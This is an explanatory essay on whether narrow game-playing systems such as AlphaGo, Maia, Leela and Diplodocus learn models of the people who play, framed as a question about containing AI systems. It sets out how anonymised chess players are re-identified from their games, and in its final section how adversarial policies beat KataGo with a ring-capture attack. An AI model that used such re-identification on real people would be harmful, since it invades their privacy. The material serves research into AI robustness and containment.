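# Can a narrow AI system learn about the world outside its task? Game-playing systems, human models and containment

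## What counts as a narrow system, and as its knowledge leaking?

Computer programs have outplayed the best people at chess since about 2005 and at Go since 2016. The chess programs of 2005 searched through millions of positions and judged them by rules of thumb that human experts had written. The Go programs, and many chess programs since, learned to play from examples or from practice. Such a program deals with only one game. It takes in a board position and produces a move, and its training includes no sentences, photographs or news reports. It seems safe to assume that it has learned only about the game.

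The assumption that a game-playing system knows only its game is less safe than it looks, because the examples it learns from often come from people. A record of a chess game between two people reflects what they noticed, overlooked and preferred, and a program trained on millions of such records might learn some of that along with the chess. Someone who believes the system knows only chess has little reason to check whether its output exploits human blind spots. In the essay *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant call for more work on advanced AI that does without knowledge of people, partly because human approval of a design is better evidence that the design is good when the system that produced it had no information about what people approve of. Knowledge of people that the system picked up unnoticed would weaken that evidence.

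A *narrow system* is an AI system trained on the data and objective of one bounded task, without broad pretraining. A large language model that plays chess is not a narrow system, because its training text describes people at length. A system's *intended domain* is the part of the world that its designers meant it to represent and act on. For a Go program, this is the positions and moves of Go. *Leakage* occurs when a system acquires knowledge of anything outside its intended domain. (Engineers also use the word for a different problem, in which test answers end up in training data.) A *human model* is an internal representation that tracks facts about people, such as their playing strength or psychology.

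### How a game-playing network learns

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers, called parameters. In Go, the input is a set of numbers showing whether each of the board's 361 points holds a black stone, a white stone or nothing. The network combines these numbers in successive layers, and the last layer gives a probability for every possible move. Before training, the parameters are random, so the moves are no better than random.

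Training adjusts a network to improve a score called the *training objective*. If the aim is to predict human moves, the training program runs the network on a position from a human game and checks what probability it gave to the move the person chose, say 5 per cent. The program uses calculus to work out whether a small increase or decrease in each parameter would raise that probability, adjusts all the parameters accordingly, and repeats the process with other positions. In symbols, training raises log p(a|s), where s is the position, a is the human move and p(a|s) is the probability the network gave that move. The logarithm makes the penalty steep when that probability is near zero. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reports 340 million such steps over about three weeks for AlphaGo, the first program to beat a professional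 at full-sized Go without a handicap. The resulting network picked the expert's move in 57 per cent of the positions held back for testing.

Learning without human games works differently, since there is no human move to match. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, set out the procedure for the program AlphaZero. Its network has a second output, v, which estimates how the game will end on a scale from −1 for a loss through 0 for a draw to +1 for a win. Before each move a search routine explores possible continuations, with the network's own estimates as a guide, and arrives at a better set of move probabilities, π. The program plays both sides by these improved probabilities until the rules settle the result, z. Training then adjusts the parameters, θ, to reduce the quantity

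l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term shrinks as the estimate v approaches the actual result. The second shrinks as the network's raw move probabilities p approach those the search found, and the third discourages very large parameters. The adjusted network then plays the next games, with its search starting from better guesses, and the process repeats.

Both objectives score only the network's output, not how it computes that output. Leakage is possible because the network can learn to compute any intermediate quantity that improves its score, even one the designers never thought of.

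### Three example systems

Three imaginary narrow systems differ in where people enter their training.

- System A learns to predict the moves that people made, from records of human games (*imitation training*).
- System B learns from the rules alone, by playing against itself (*self-play*).
- System C learns to win against people, or against programs that copy how people play.

Maia is the real program closest to System A. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) used AlphaZero's network design but trained it on human games from the chess website Lichess instead of self-play. They trained it to predict the move a human would play rather than the best move, and dropped the search routine because looking ahead made the predictions worse.

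Self-play dates back to at least the 1950s, when Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote a checkers program that learned partly by playing against itself, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018). The clearest cases of System B are AlphaZero and its predecessor AlphaGo Zero. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, lists what was built into AlphaGo Zero: the rules, a scoring method, a network shaped to the 19-by-19 grid, and the fact that the rules stay the same when the board is rotated or mirrored, or when the colours are swapped (apart from the compensation for moving second). AlphaGo Zero started by playing at random. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

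AlphaGo started as System A and ended as a mixture. Silver and colleagues trained its first network on positions from 160,000 games by players ranked 6 to 9 dan on an online Go server. They then trained a copy of that network to win games against earlier versions of itself, and the copy beat the original more than 80 per cent of the time. But in the finished program they used the original network, which predicted human moves, to propose candidates for the search, because it worked better there than the stronger copy. They guessed that this was because people consider a wider range of promising moves. So human play still shaped AlphaGo's choices when it played the European champion Fan Hui. A later version, AlphaGo Master, used the same learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but again started from human games.

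System B's play can still look human. Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero discovered, and frequently played, each of the twelve most common openings in an online database of human chess during self-play. Any learner may find some features of good chess with enough practice, so a resemblance to human play is weak evidence of knowledge about people.

System C has only a rough counterpart. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, plays "odds" games online, in which it starts without a knight, a rook or even its queen and has to rely on the opponent's mistakes. According to a participant's forum post, *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, the project first used a setting called contempt, which makes the program treat its opponent as the weaker side, and later got much stronger play from networks trained for particular handicaps. The project's report *Leela Odds Tournament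 in Jerusalem* (2025) estimates that, in slow games, a player needs a rating of about 2600, which is strong grandmaster level, to break even against Leela when it starts without a knight. But a training opponent that makes mistakes need not be human. An engine with a limited search also blunders, though not in the way people do. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg limited the engine Stockfish to various search depths, even the shallow versions matched the moves of stronger players more often than those of weaker players. A proper System C would train against people, or against something like Maia.

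What counts as leakage depends on what the designers wanted. System A's intended domain is limited to positions and moves, so a representation of who made the moves lies outside it. Maia's intended domain includes playing strength, because its designers wanted predictions for particular levels of skill and trained nine separate networks, one for each band of ratings from 1100 to 1900. A trace of the players' nationality or state of mind would still be leakage.

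### Strength as a hidden fact

Playing strength is the simplest fact about a person that a game record might give away, and the easiest to check, because game servers measure it. An *Elo rating* states a player's strength as a number computed from game results. Only differences between ratings carry meaning. Under the standard formula a player rated d points above an opponent can expect to score

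1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

which is 50 per cent for equals and 79 per cent for a lead of 230 points. Silver and colleagues rated AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 and AlphaGo Master at 4,858. For that gap the formula gives 87 per cent, and in a match of 100 games AlphaGo Zero won 89. Ratings from separate pools of players do not compare, so a 2700 on Leela's internal scale is not a human 2700. On Lichess, which uses a descendant of the Elo system, the mean was 1525 when Maia's makers collected their data, and one player in ten stood above 2000.

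A list of the moves in a game does not include the players' strength, though strength greatly influences which moves they make. A fact like this, which is missing from the data but influences it, is called a *latent variable*. Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014) describe one in *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, their paper on a forerunner of AlphaGo. Their archive held more games by weaker dan players than by stronger ones, so a network trained without the players' ranks would mostly imitate the weaker players. They added the player's rank to the input, so it was no longer latent. The trained network could then imitate players of a chosen rank. Against a fixed opponent, it won 49 per cent of games with the rank set to 1 dan and 68 per cent with the rank set to 9 dan. AlphaGo's inputs do not include rank, so the individual player's strength remained latent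 in that system.

*Mutual information* measures how much one quantity reveals about another, on average, in bits; one bit settles a question with two equally likely answers. For example, suppose a chess position has a pawn that looks free for White's queen to capture, but capturing it allows checkmate along White's back row. Suppose also that 40 per cent of weak players take the pawn, 10 per cent of strong players do (the figures are invented), and the two groups are equally large. Before the move, an observer who doesn't know the player has one bit of uncertainty about whether the player is weak or strong. If the player takes the pawn, the chance that they are weak rises from 50 to 80 per cent. If they leave it, the chance falls to 40 per cent. Averaged over both outcomes, seeing the move removes about 0.09 bits of uncertainty. This is the mutual information between the move and the player's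 strength, and it would be zero if both groups took the pawn equally often.

### Information, representation and use

People who discuss what a game program "knows" about its players often conflate three claims: that the data contain information about people, that the trained system represents this information, and that the system uses it in its behaviour. The pawn example helps distinguish these claims.

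The game records contain the 0.09 bits whether or not anyone trains a network on them. Real game records almost certainly contain information about players' strength too, because each Maia network predicted best for players at or near the level whose games it had trained on, which could not happen if weak and strong players moved alike. This does not show that any single Maia network distinguishes weak players from strong ones, because the researchers had sorted the games by rating beforehand.

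A system represents a player's strength if some pattern in its activations, the intermediate numbers that the network computes, varies reliably with that strength. A system may not do this even if its data contains information about strength. Suppose System A receives one position at a time, with no history. In the pawn position, its best prediction is that White captures 25 per cent of the time, the average over both groups, and it can learn that figure without distinguishing the groups internally. If it also receives the earlier moves, and White has already made two beginner's mistakes, a better prediction is nearer 40 per cent, and an internal estimate of strength would help to reach it. Training may or may not have produced such an estimate in a particular network, and the network's design does not settle the question. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of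 Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) notes, in its comparison with Maia, that Maia does not explicitly model the thinking behind human moves, which leaves open what the network may have learned implicitly.

A system can also represent something without using it. A program might, like AlphaGo, begin with imitation and then train to win against copies of itself, and still estimate its opponent's strength because of the first stage. Playing Black, one move before the pawn position, it can either leave the pawn as bait or play a sounder move. The bait never works against its own copies, so it has learned to play the sounder move every time. An investigator might be able to tell from its activations that an opponent is weak, even though the program plays exactly the same way against a beginner as against a master.

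A system uses its estimate if the estimate changes its output. System A would forecast 40 per cent instead of 25, for example, and System C would leave the bait for weak opponents but not for strong ones. Behaviour that benefits from human error is easy to mistake for this. The Lichess blog post *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* describes how Leela, in odds games, avoids exchanging pieces even when this weakens its position, and steers towards pawn structures that few people have experience with. The post presents this as deliberate exploitation of human play, but it may only be a fixed habit that works against fallible opponents in general. A program that leaves the bait for everyone will also catch weak players, without representing anything about the opponent. The habit explanation would be ruled out only if the program's choice in the same position changed with the opponent's strength.

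## What do game records reveal about the people who played?

In the invented pawn example, one capture gave about 0.09 bits of information about a player's strength. A real record holds thousands of moves by the same person, and these small hints add up. Several research groups have measured how much they reveal by identifying players from games with the names removed. They call this task *behavioural stylometry*, after the older practice of attributing anonymous texts by their style.

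### Finding one player among thousands

McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, began with Maia, the network that predicts human moves at a given strength. They picked 400 Lichess players who had each played at least 20,000 games, and continued Maia's training on each player's games separately. This gave them 400 personal copies, each of which predicted its own player's moves 4 to 5 percentage points more accurately than the best-fitting ordinary Maia. To identify the player behind a fresh set of games, they ran every copy on those games and chose the one that predicted the most moves correctly. Random guessing would succeed 0.25 per cent of the time. Their method did far better, though its accuracy depended heavily on how much of the record it had:

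| Games available | All moves | After ply 10 | After ply 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 86% | 47% | 11% |
| 30 | 94% | 81% | 26% |
| 100 | 98.3% | 95% | 55% |

(A *ply* is a move by one side, so leaving out 30 plies removes each player's first 15 moves.)

The right copy has only a slight advantage on any one move. McIlroy-Young and colleagues give typical accuracies of 55 per cent for the right copy and 50 per cent for a wrong one. If each prediction is independent and the player makes 40 moves a game, then over 100 games the right copy averages 2,200 correct predictions and a wrong one 2,000, while luck typically shifts either count by only about 30. Over ten games the averages are 220 and 200 and luck typically shifts either count by about 10, so there is a good chance that at least one of the 399 wrong copies scores higher than the right one.

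Mistakes alone are enough to identify people. When the researchers kept only blunders, which they defined as moves that cut the player's chance of winning by more than 10 per cent, accuracy on 100 games was 98.9 per cent. They concluded that mistakes reveal more about who is playing than other moves do. The gain over 98.3 per cent is weak support for that, since it amounts to two or three players in 400, but blunders were only about a third of the moves. People differ in which mistakes they make. The size of the errors is almost useless by itself, as a simple classifier that saw only how much each move worsened the player's position peaked at 1.4 per cent.

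Running a separate network for every candidate becomes impractical with thousands of them. McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style*, used a single network that turns each game into a list of 512 numbers. The network first summarises each of the player's moves from the board before and after it. A transformer, the design behind most language models, then combines these summaries into the 512 numbers, and the average over several games serves as a portrait of the player. The training objective comes from research on recognising speakers by their voices. For each game, the training program computes a similarity S_k to the portrait of every player k in a batch of 40, and reduces

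L = −S_j + log Σ_k exp(S_k)

where j is the player who really played the game. This pulls the game towards its own player's portrait and pushes it away from the others. The training set held 63.7 million fast games by 16,181 amateurs with ratings between 1000 and 2000.

The main test used 2,844 amateurs with at least 10,000 games each. The researchers made one profile of each player from 100 known games and another from 100 unlabelled games, then matched each unlabelled profile to the closest known one. The match was correct 98 per cent of the time. Much of that success comes from openings, because players memorise a few opening sequences and repeat them. A simple baseline that used only five opening moves per game got 93 per cent. When the researchers left out the first 15 moves, the network's accuracy fell to 85 per cent and the baseline's to 27 per cent. For the 578 players whose games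 were not used in training, these figures were 86 and 24 per cent, so the network had learned something about how players differ in general.

Even the late-move result may partly reflect openings, since an opening shapes the position for many moves afterwards. The profiles built from late moves still grouped players by their favourite first move. When the researchers split a player's games as White by whether they began with the king's pawn or the queen's pawn, the profiles of the two halves were on average as far apart as those of two different people. The personal copies of Maia are less affected by this because they are scored only on how well they predict the move in a given position, not on whether they recognise the position as typical of the player. On the same 400 players and the same late moves, their accuracy was 55 per cent, against 95 for the transformer. Traces of the opening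 may explain part of that gap.

Differences in playing strength do not explain the result. McIlroy-Young and colleagues still identified 92.6 per cent of players in a smaller pool whose ratings all fell within a narrow band around 1900.

### Stronger players, fewer games

Top players are much harder to tell apart than amateurs. The network trained on amateurs had to identify 408 leading online players, including some of the world's best, in a pool of 2,157. From move 15 onwards, it was right 31 per cent of the time, against 4 per cent for the baseline, so what it learned from amateurs partly carries over to grandmasters. As Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mixture of Masters*, training on strong players instead lowered accuracy slightly, to 27 per cent, even on players from the training set. They attribute this to top players converging on objectively good moves, which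 leaves less room for habit. Their own classifier, which uses pictures of the board, was tested on ten elite grandmasters. The right player was among its first three guesses 68 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent by chance.

In *Matilda*, Carlson (2026) found a similar limit in move prediction. For players rated above 2500, adding the player's identity to a system that already used their rating cut its average log loss by only 0.4 per cent.

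For amateurs, newer methods need far fewer games from each person. The personal copies of Maia beat ordinary Maia only for players with about 5,000 games or more. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Imitate with Less*, reduced this to 20 games with a system called Maia4All. It first learns from "prototype" players with many recorded games, then describes a newcomer as a blend of similar prototypes and adjusts the blend to fit the newcomer's games. Given about 20 games, the part that matches players to prototypes picked the right one out of 1,100 candidates 89 per cent of the time. This test is easier than it sounds, because the candidates were the prototypes on which the matching network had trained, and they came in equal numbers from 11 levels of strength, so strength alone would narrow the choice to 100. The method also depends on other people's data, since it needs around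 2,500 games from each prototype, according to *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026).

Omi, Caccia and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale*, gave each player a *style vector*, a list of 256 numbers that sets how strongly each of a shared set of adjustments is applied to one network. To identify someone, they fitted a new vector to the unlabelled games and looked for the nearest vector on file. From 100 chess games, they found the right player among 47,864 in 94.4 per cent of cases. For players new to the system, the figure was 87.6 per cent in a pool of 10,000. These figures probably include openings, as the older results beside them do. The method also identified 86.7 per cent of players in a pool of 2,000 in Rocket League, a video game in which cars play football.

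### Counting the bits

Accuracy figures from pools of different sizes are hard to compare, and bits put them on one scale. Picking one of n equally likely players takes log₂ n bits, which for 400 players is about 8.6. If a classifier never erred, the games would have to contain all 8.6. For a classifier that errs at a rate e, *Fano's inequality* limits the uncertainty that can remain after its guess:

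remaining uncertainty ≤ h(e) + e·log₂(n − 1)

Here h(e) = −e·log₂ e − (1 − e)·log₂(1 − e) is the uncertainty about whether the guess is right. The other term covers the cases where it is wrong and any of the n − 1 other players might be the answer. With 98.3 per cent accuracy, e is 0.017 and the two terms come to 0.12 and 0.15 bits. The 100 games must therefore hold at least 8.64 − 0.27, or about 8.4 bits, about who played them. The same sum for the other experiments gives:

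| Method and evidence | Pool | Accuracy | Most the test could show | Least the games contain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal copies, 10 games after ply 30 | 400 | 11% | 8.6 bits | 0.5 bits |
| Personal copies, 100 whole games | 400 | 98.3% | 8.6 bits | 8.4 bits |
| Maia4All, about 20 games | 1,100 | 89% | 10.1 bits | 8.5 bits |
| Transformer, 100 games from move 15 | 2,844 | 85.4% | 11.5 bits | 9.2 bits |
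| Transformer, 100 whole games | 2,844 | 98.2% | 11.5 bits | 11.1 bits |
| Style vectors, 100 games | 47,864 | 94.4% | 15.5 bits | 14.4 bits |

The last column gives lower bounds. A better classifier might extract more information from the same games, and the calculation gives no credit for wrong guesses, although they may still rule out some players. The size of the pool also limits how much a test can show. A perfect score among 400 players shows at most 8.6 bits, even if the games contain enough information to identify one account among the 11 million on Lichess, which takes 23.4 bits. The figure for 100 games rises from 8.4 to 14.4 bits mostly because researchers set harder tests.

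### Personality, age and gender

All these bits concern which account made the moves. A system could get a player's age or nationality from a label such as "player 31,207" only if it also had a file on that player, and a narrow system has no such files. To learn that a player is young or anxious, it would need some pattern that young or anxious people share in their play, including people whose games it has never seen. There is much less evidence for such patterns than for individual style. McIlroy-Young and colleagues did not check their portraits for gender or nationality, because the Lichess data include neither.

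In *Personality and Behavior in Role-based Online Games*, Wang, Sapienza and colleagues (2019) compared players' personality test scores with their match records in League of Legends, a video game in which two teams of five fight to destroy each other's base. The 811 verified players took a ten-question test of five broad traits, such as extraversion and conscientiousness. Across the whole sample, the correlations were weak. Stronger correlations appeared only after the researchers excluded everyone who had finished the test in under two minutes and then, for each trait, everyone whose score fell in the middle half.

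Both cuts weaken the result. Comparing only the extremes makes a faint relationship look stronger than it is among ordinary players. Wang and colleagues also report an average response time of 50 seconds for the ten questions, with a standard deviation of 25. With that average and spread, at most about 11 per cent of a group can take longer than two minutes. If the figures describe the 811 players, the first cut left at most about 90, and the second would have removed around half of those.

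The published effect sizes are also hard to believe. When kills are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the coefficient linking them to extraversion is 17.28, but the trait scale runs only from 1 to 7, so the coefficient can hardly describe a difference between real players. The researchers also did not test whether their models predicted the personality of anyone outside the sample. The older studies they review are no stronger evidence, since one relied on 205 World of Warcraft players to describe their own behaviour and another found its correlations among 44 players of Neverwinter Nights.

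Wang and colleagues included age and gender only as background factors in the League of Legends study. Both helped account for the number of kills, for example, so play in that game probably carries some trace of them. But the researchers did not measure how often anyone could guess a player's age or gender from their play, and only 129 of the players were women. League of Legends also gives players more ways to express their personality than chess does, since they choose among 141 characters and can help or neglect their teammates. Chess records may still hold traces of temperament or age, but these studies give little reason to think that anyone could infer either reliably.

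### From the records to a trained system

All the identification methods relied on knowing who had played each training game. The transformer and Maia4All's matching network trained on games labelled with the player's account. The personal copies and the style vectors trained only to predict moves, but the researchers had first sorted the games by player. The results show what information the records contain, but not what a system would learn from unlabelled games by many different players. Frisoni and colleagues do, however, mention a move-predicting network that learned to estimate players' strength.

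The contents of the records do set an upper limit. Let H stand for facts about people, D for the training data and M for the trained network. If the people affect the network only through the data, then

I(H; M) ≤ I(H; D)

where I is mutual information. This is the *data-processing inequality*: no calculation on the data can add information about where they came from. The condition fails if the design itself carries information about people. Maia's makers sorted its training games by rating, for instance, and the team behind the personal copies tuned the training on 96 other players. In such cases the limit becomes I(H; D, C), where C stands for the design choices.

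This limit is high for System A, which imitates human moves. Its training data could hold 14 bits or more about the identity of each player with 100 games in the archive, along with whatever the moves reveal about strength and habits. The trained system has much less information about a new player because it has only what it learned in training and the moves it is given. If it starts afresh with each game, it cannot combine evidence from 100 games. The 8.4 bits in the 400-player study average about 0.002 bits a move over some 4,000 moves.

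System B generates its own games from the rules and random numbers, so its limit is I(H; R, C), where R stands for the rules. The rules of Go are the same whoever plays, so they contain no information about any individual player. Design choices could still introduce some. If engineers kept whichever settings did best against human opponents, those settings would contain a little information about how those opponents played.

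An observer might learn something about people in general from a game's rules, since people made them. Go's 19-by-19 board suggests players who find that size neither trivial nor hopeless. Chess allows a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, which would suit players who get tired. But these inferences are easy only for someone who already knows what people are like, and very different beings might have settled on the same rules. The mutual information between the rules and their makers has no definite value until someone lists the possible makers and assigns each a probability. Such a list exists for the players on Lichess, but any list of Go's possible inventors would be guesswork.

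## When does training reward a model of people?

Game records can contain a lot of information about the people who played, but training pushes a network to learn only what improves its score. Whether a fact about people improves the score depends on the training objective. For System A, which predicts human moves, simple arithmetic shows how much each fact helps.

### Predicting human moves

For each move, System A pays a penalty of −log₂ of the probability it gave to the move the person chose. Even a perfect predictor that sees only the position pays an average penalty, H(A|S), because people do not all choose the same move in the same position. If the predictor also knows a latent variable, such as the player's strength, the average penalty falls to H(A|S,Z). The gain is

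H(A|S) − H(A|S,Z) = I(A;Z|S)

which is the mutual information between the next move and the latent variable, given the position.

Suppose strong players find the best move 90 per cent of the time, weak players find it 50 per cent of the time, and the two groups are equally large. The system has to predict only whether the player finds the best move. If the player's group is unknown, the best forecast is 70 per cent, and the average penalty is 0.881 bits. If the group is known, the average penalty is 0.469 bits for strong players and 1 bit for weak ones, or 0.735 bits overall. Knowing the player's strength reduces the average penalty by 0.147 bits per move (calculated before rounding).

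System A has to infer a player's group from earlier moves. Each best move multiplies the odds that the player is strong by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and each miss divides them by 5. Ten best moves in a row put the odds at 1.8¹⁰, or about 357 to 1, but most players have more mixed records. If every position is equally hard, the predictor gains an average of 0.025 bits from one earlier move and 0.117 bits from ten, out of a possible 0.147.

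A system can get this gain just by keeping a running count of the player's best moves and misses. That count is a very crude model of a human, but it tracks a fact about the player. Training no longer rewards inferring the player's strength if the designers supply the player's rank, as Maddison and colleagues did.

Subtler facts about people earn less, because each one is worth only what the earlier ones left unexplained:

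I(A;Z₁,Z₂|S) = I(A;Z₁|S) + I(A;Z₂|S,Z₁)

Suppose half the strong players are cautious and find the best move 92 per cent of the time, while the other half are bold and find it 88 per cent of the time. Adding temperament to a predictor that already uses players' strength improves its predictions by 0.0032 bits per move, about one forty-fifth of the improvement from adding strength. For small differences like this one, the improvement shrinks with the square of the difference, so halving the difference would cut the improvement to a quarter.

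Temperament is also harder to infer than strength. Forty moves by a strong player provide at most 0.13 of the one bit needed to tell whether the player is cautious or bold, so a system that starts afresh with each game could get only a small part of an already small gain. Carlson's result fits this pattern, since a top player's identity added very little once the system had the rating. If a fact such as age affects the moves at all, knowing it brings some gain, but a network has many larger gains to find first, most of them about chess.

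### Winning against copies of itself

System B's objective is to win. Chess and Go are *zero-sum* games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and both players can see the whole board. The value of a position under perfect play, v(s), then follows from the rules alone. When it is the program's turn,

v(s) = max over moves a of v(s after a)

and when it is the opponent's turn, the same formula holds with the minimum in place of the maximum. The calculation starts from finished games, whose results the rules determine, and works backwards. It needs no information about the opponent.

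No computer can finish this calculation for chess or Go, but self-play is meant to approximate the result. Sound self-play methods for two-player zero-sum games converge on a strategy that, in a balanced game, will not lose on average against any opponent (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*). This holds for poker too, although players cannot see each other's cards.

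Such a strategy does no worse when the opponent makes mistakes. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a two-move game. The program chooses the branch that guarantees it at least 3 points. It gets 3 if the person makes the best reply and 7 if the person makes the wrong one.

A strategy that never loses may still win less often than it could. For example, a program that could predict which traps beginners fall for could turn some draws against them into wins. But System B never plays people, and the only beginners it plays are its own early versions, so its training doesn't reward it for distinguishing one human opponent from another.

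### Games that need cooperation

Mistakes have the opposite effect when the players share a score. In a second example from Carroll and colleagues, the program assumes its partner will also play perfectly, so it chooses a branch where the pair can earn 8 points. The partner makes a mistake and they get 1 point, the worst result in the game. A program that expected the mistake could have chosen the other branch.

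Carroll and colleagues tested this in a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, plate it and serve it, and both receive 20 points. For each of five kitchens, the researchers recorded about 16 games between people, split the recordings in half and trained a separate network on each half to imitate the players. One network became a training partner, and the other stood in for a person in the tests.

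Agents trained by self-play scored very well with copies of themselves but much worse with the stand-in. Agents trained with the imitator as a partner did better with the stand-in. The researchers then recruited 60 people online and paired each with one type of agent. The agent trained with the imitator scored higher than the self-play agents in three kitchens and about the same as the best self-play agent in the other two. The overall difference was statistically significant but smaller than in the simulations, possibly because people learned to work around the agents' habits.

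The self-play agents had adapted too closely to partners like themselves. In one kitchen they used only the top pot, and waited beside it while the person filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen their strategy relied on everyone walking round in a particular direction, and they kept bumping into people until the people gave way.

These results don't show that the better agent contained a model of people. The imitator was more erratic than a self-play partner, so practising with it may simply have prepared the agent for a wider range of situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, partly because agents trained with a population of different partners had the same problems, but they did not rule it out.

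Later work gives the alternative some support. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes an agent, CoMeDi, trained on many ways of working together. With human partners in the ring-shaped kitchen, it scored higher than people did with an expert human partner. But variety in training only helps if it includes what people want. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), an agent that had practised with various high-scoring partners ignored a person's preference for cooking with tomatoes. It added onions to the tomatoes, which made the soup worthless.

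Diplomacy mixes cooperation with competition. Seven players command armies and fleets on a map of Europe and compete for 34 supply centres. They reveal their orders at once, and a unit can support another player's attack, so a player without help from others is unlikely to win. Bakhtin and colleagues used the version without conversation, in which players signal their intentions only through their moves. They argue that even unlimited self-play would not be enough for such games, because there may be countless workable conventions for cooperation and people use only a few. For example, a program that invented its own language through self-play would almost certainly not arrive at English.

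Their agent, Diplodocus, plans with a modified objective for each player i:

u_i(π_i, π_−i) − λ·D(π_i‖τ_i)

The term u_i is the player's expected result when it follows strategy π_i and the others follow π_−i. The network τ_i imitates human play, and D measures how far π_i departs from it. A player with a large λ behaves much as people do, while one with a small λ mostly pursues the best result. During planning, Diplodocus treats the players' λ values as varying between 0.0001 and 0.1, but after the first turn it chooses its own orders with the smallest value. It can therefore account for human habits in others without adopting them all itself.

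Bakhtin and colleagues ran a tournament of 200 games with 62 people. Each game had one program and six people, who did not know which player was the program. The seven scores in a game add up to 100 per cent, so an average player gets about 14. Two versions of Diplodocus averaged 27 and 26 per cent over 50 games each, and ranked first and third among the 43 participants with at least five games. DORA, an agent trained by self-play without human data, averaged 13 per cent and came 32nd. The margins of error, 3 or 4 points, were too large to show that Diplodocus was better than the best people, but much smaller than its lead over DORA. DORA's method had produced superhuman play in a two-player version of Diplomacy, where cooperation has no value.

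Starting from human games was not enough to keep an agent close to human play. Another agent, DNVI, learned to imitate people and then trained by self-play without the penalty for departing from human play. It became worse at predicting human moves as self-play continued. AlphaGo's training also went from imitation to self-play, so its stronger copy may have drifted in the same way. DNVI's network may still have represented things about people, though, even if they no longer affected its moves.

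### Learning one opponent's weaknesses

System C trains to beat a particular kind of opponent, so a model of that opponent's mistakes helps it win. The opponent in the best-studied real example is a program. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained attackers to defeat KataGo, the strongest openly available Go program, which learned by self-play.

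An attacker started with a random network and played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo, learning only from its own side's moves. When its search needed a reply from KataGo, it used KataGo's own network to predict the likely move instead of assuming that KataGo would play as the attacker did. The researchers started with early, weak versions of KataGo so that the attacker could make progress, then moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

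The first attacker exploited the rules by getting KataGo, which was playing without search, to pass too early and end the game while behind on points. It won 99.9 per cent of games after training with 0.13 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then blocked this trick and trained a new attacker, which found a more serious weakness. It drew KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

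The ring attack won 97 per cent of games against KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, more than it needs to beat the best people. The attacker still won 36 of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Yet amateurs beat the attacker easily, because it had learned to beat KataGo without learning to play Go well. Its skill was partly specific to the version it had trained against, and an attack that worked on the latest KataGo did not work well on a much earlier one. The attacker won only 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. A Go expert on the research team learned the idea from the attacker's games and, without a computer's help, won more than 90 per cent of his games against a KataGo program online. He won one game after giving the program nine free stones at the start.

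These results show that training can find and exploit a fixed opponent's weaknesses, but not that the attacker's network represents anything about KataGo. The researchers supplied the model of KataGo that guided the attacker's search, and the network may have learned only habits that work against KataGo. The attack worked even though the model was inaccurate, since it left out KataGo's own search.

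Training a program on people in the same way would be much harder. A person won't play the same way for millions of games, and no one can supply a copy of a person's decision process for the search to use. The practical substitute would be an imitator such as Maia, which makes human-like mistakes and never tires or learns. Training against Maia would reward a program for finding those mistakes, though some of the tactics it learned might work only on Maia.

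The attacks also show that real self-play programs can fall well short of the guarantee for perfect play. In Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, David Wu, who first developed KataGo, calls strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not in the worst cases.

KataGo's team responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original attacker then lost all 50 games against one of the retrained networks. After more training, however, the attacker won 47 per cent of games against the same network when it searched 4,096 positions per move. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, went on to test later versions of this defence and two others. For one of these they alternated between attacker and defender for nine rounds, training each against the latest version of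 the other. For the other they replaced KataGo's type of network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They trained new attackers against each defence:

| Defended program | New attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
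| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

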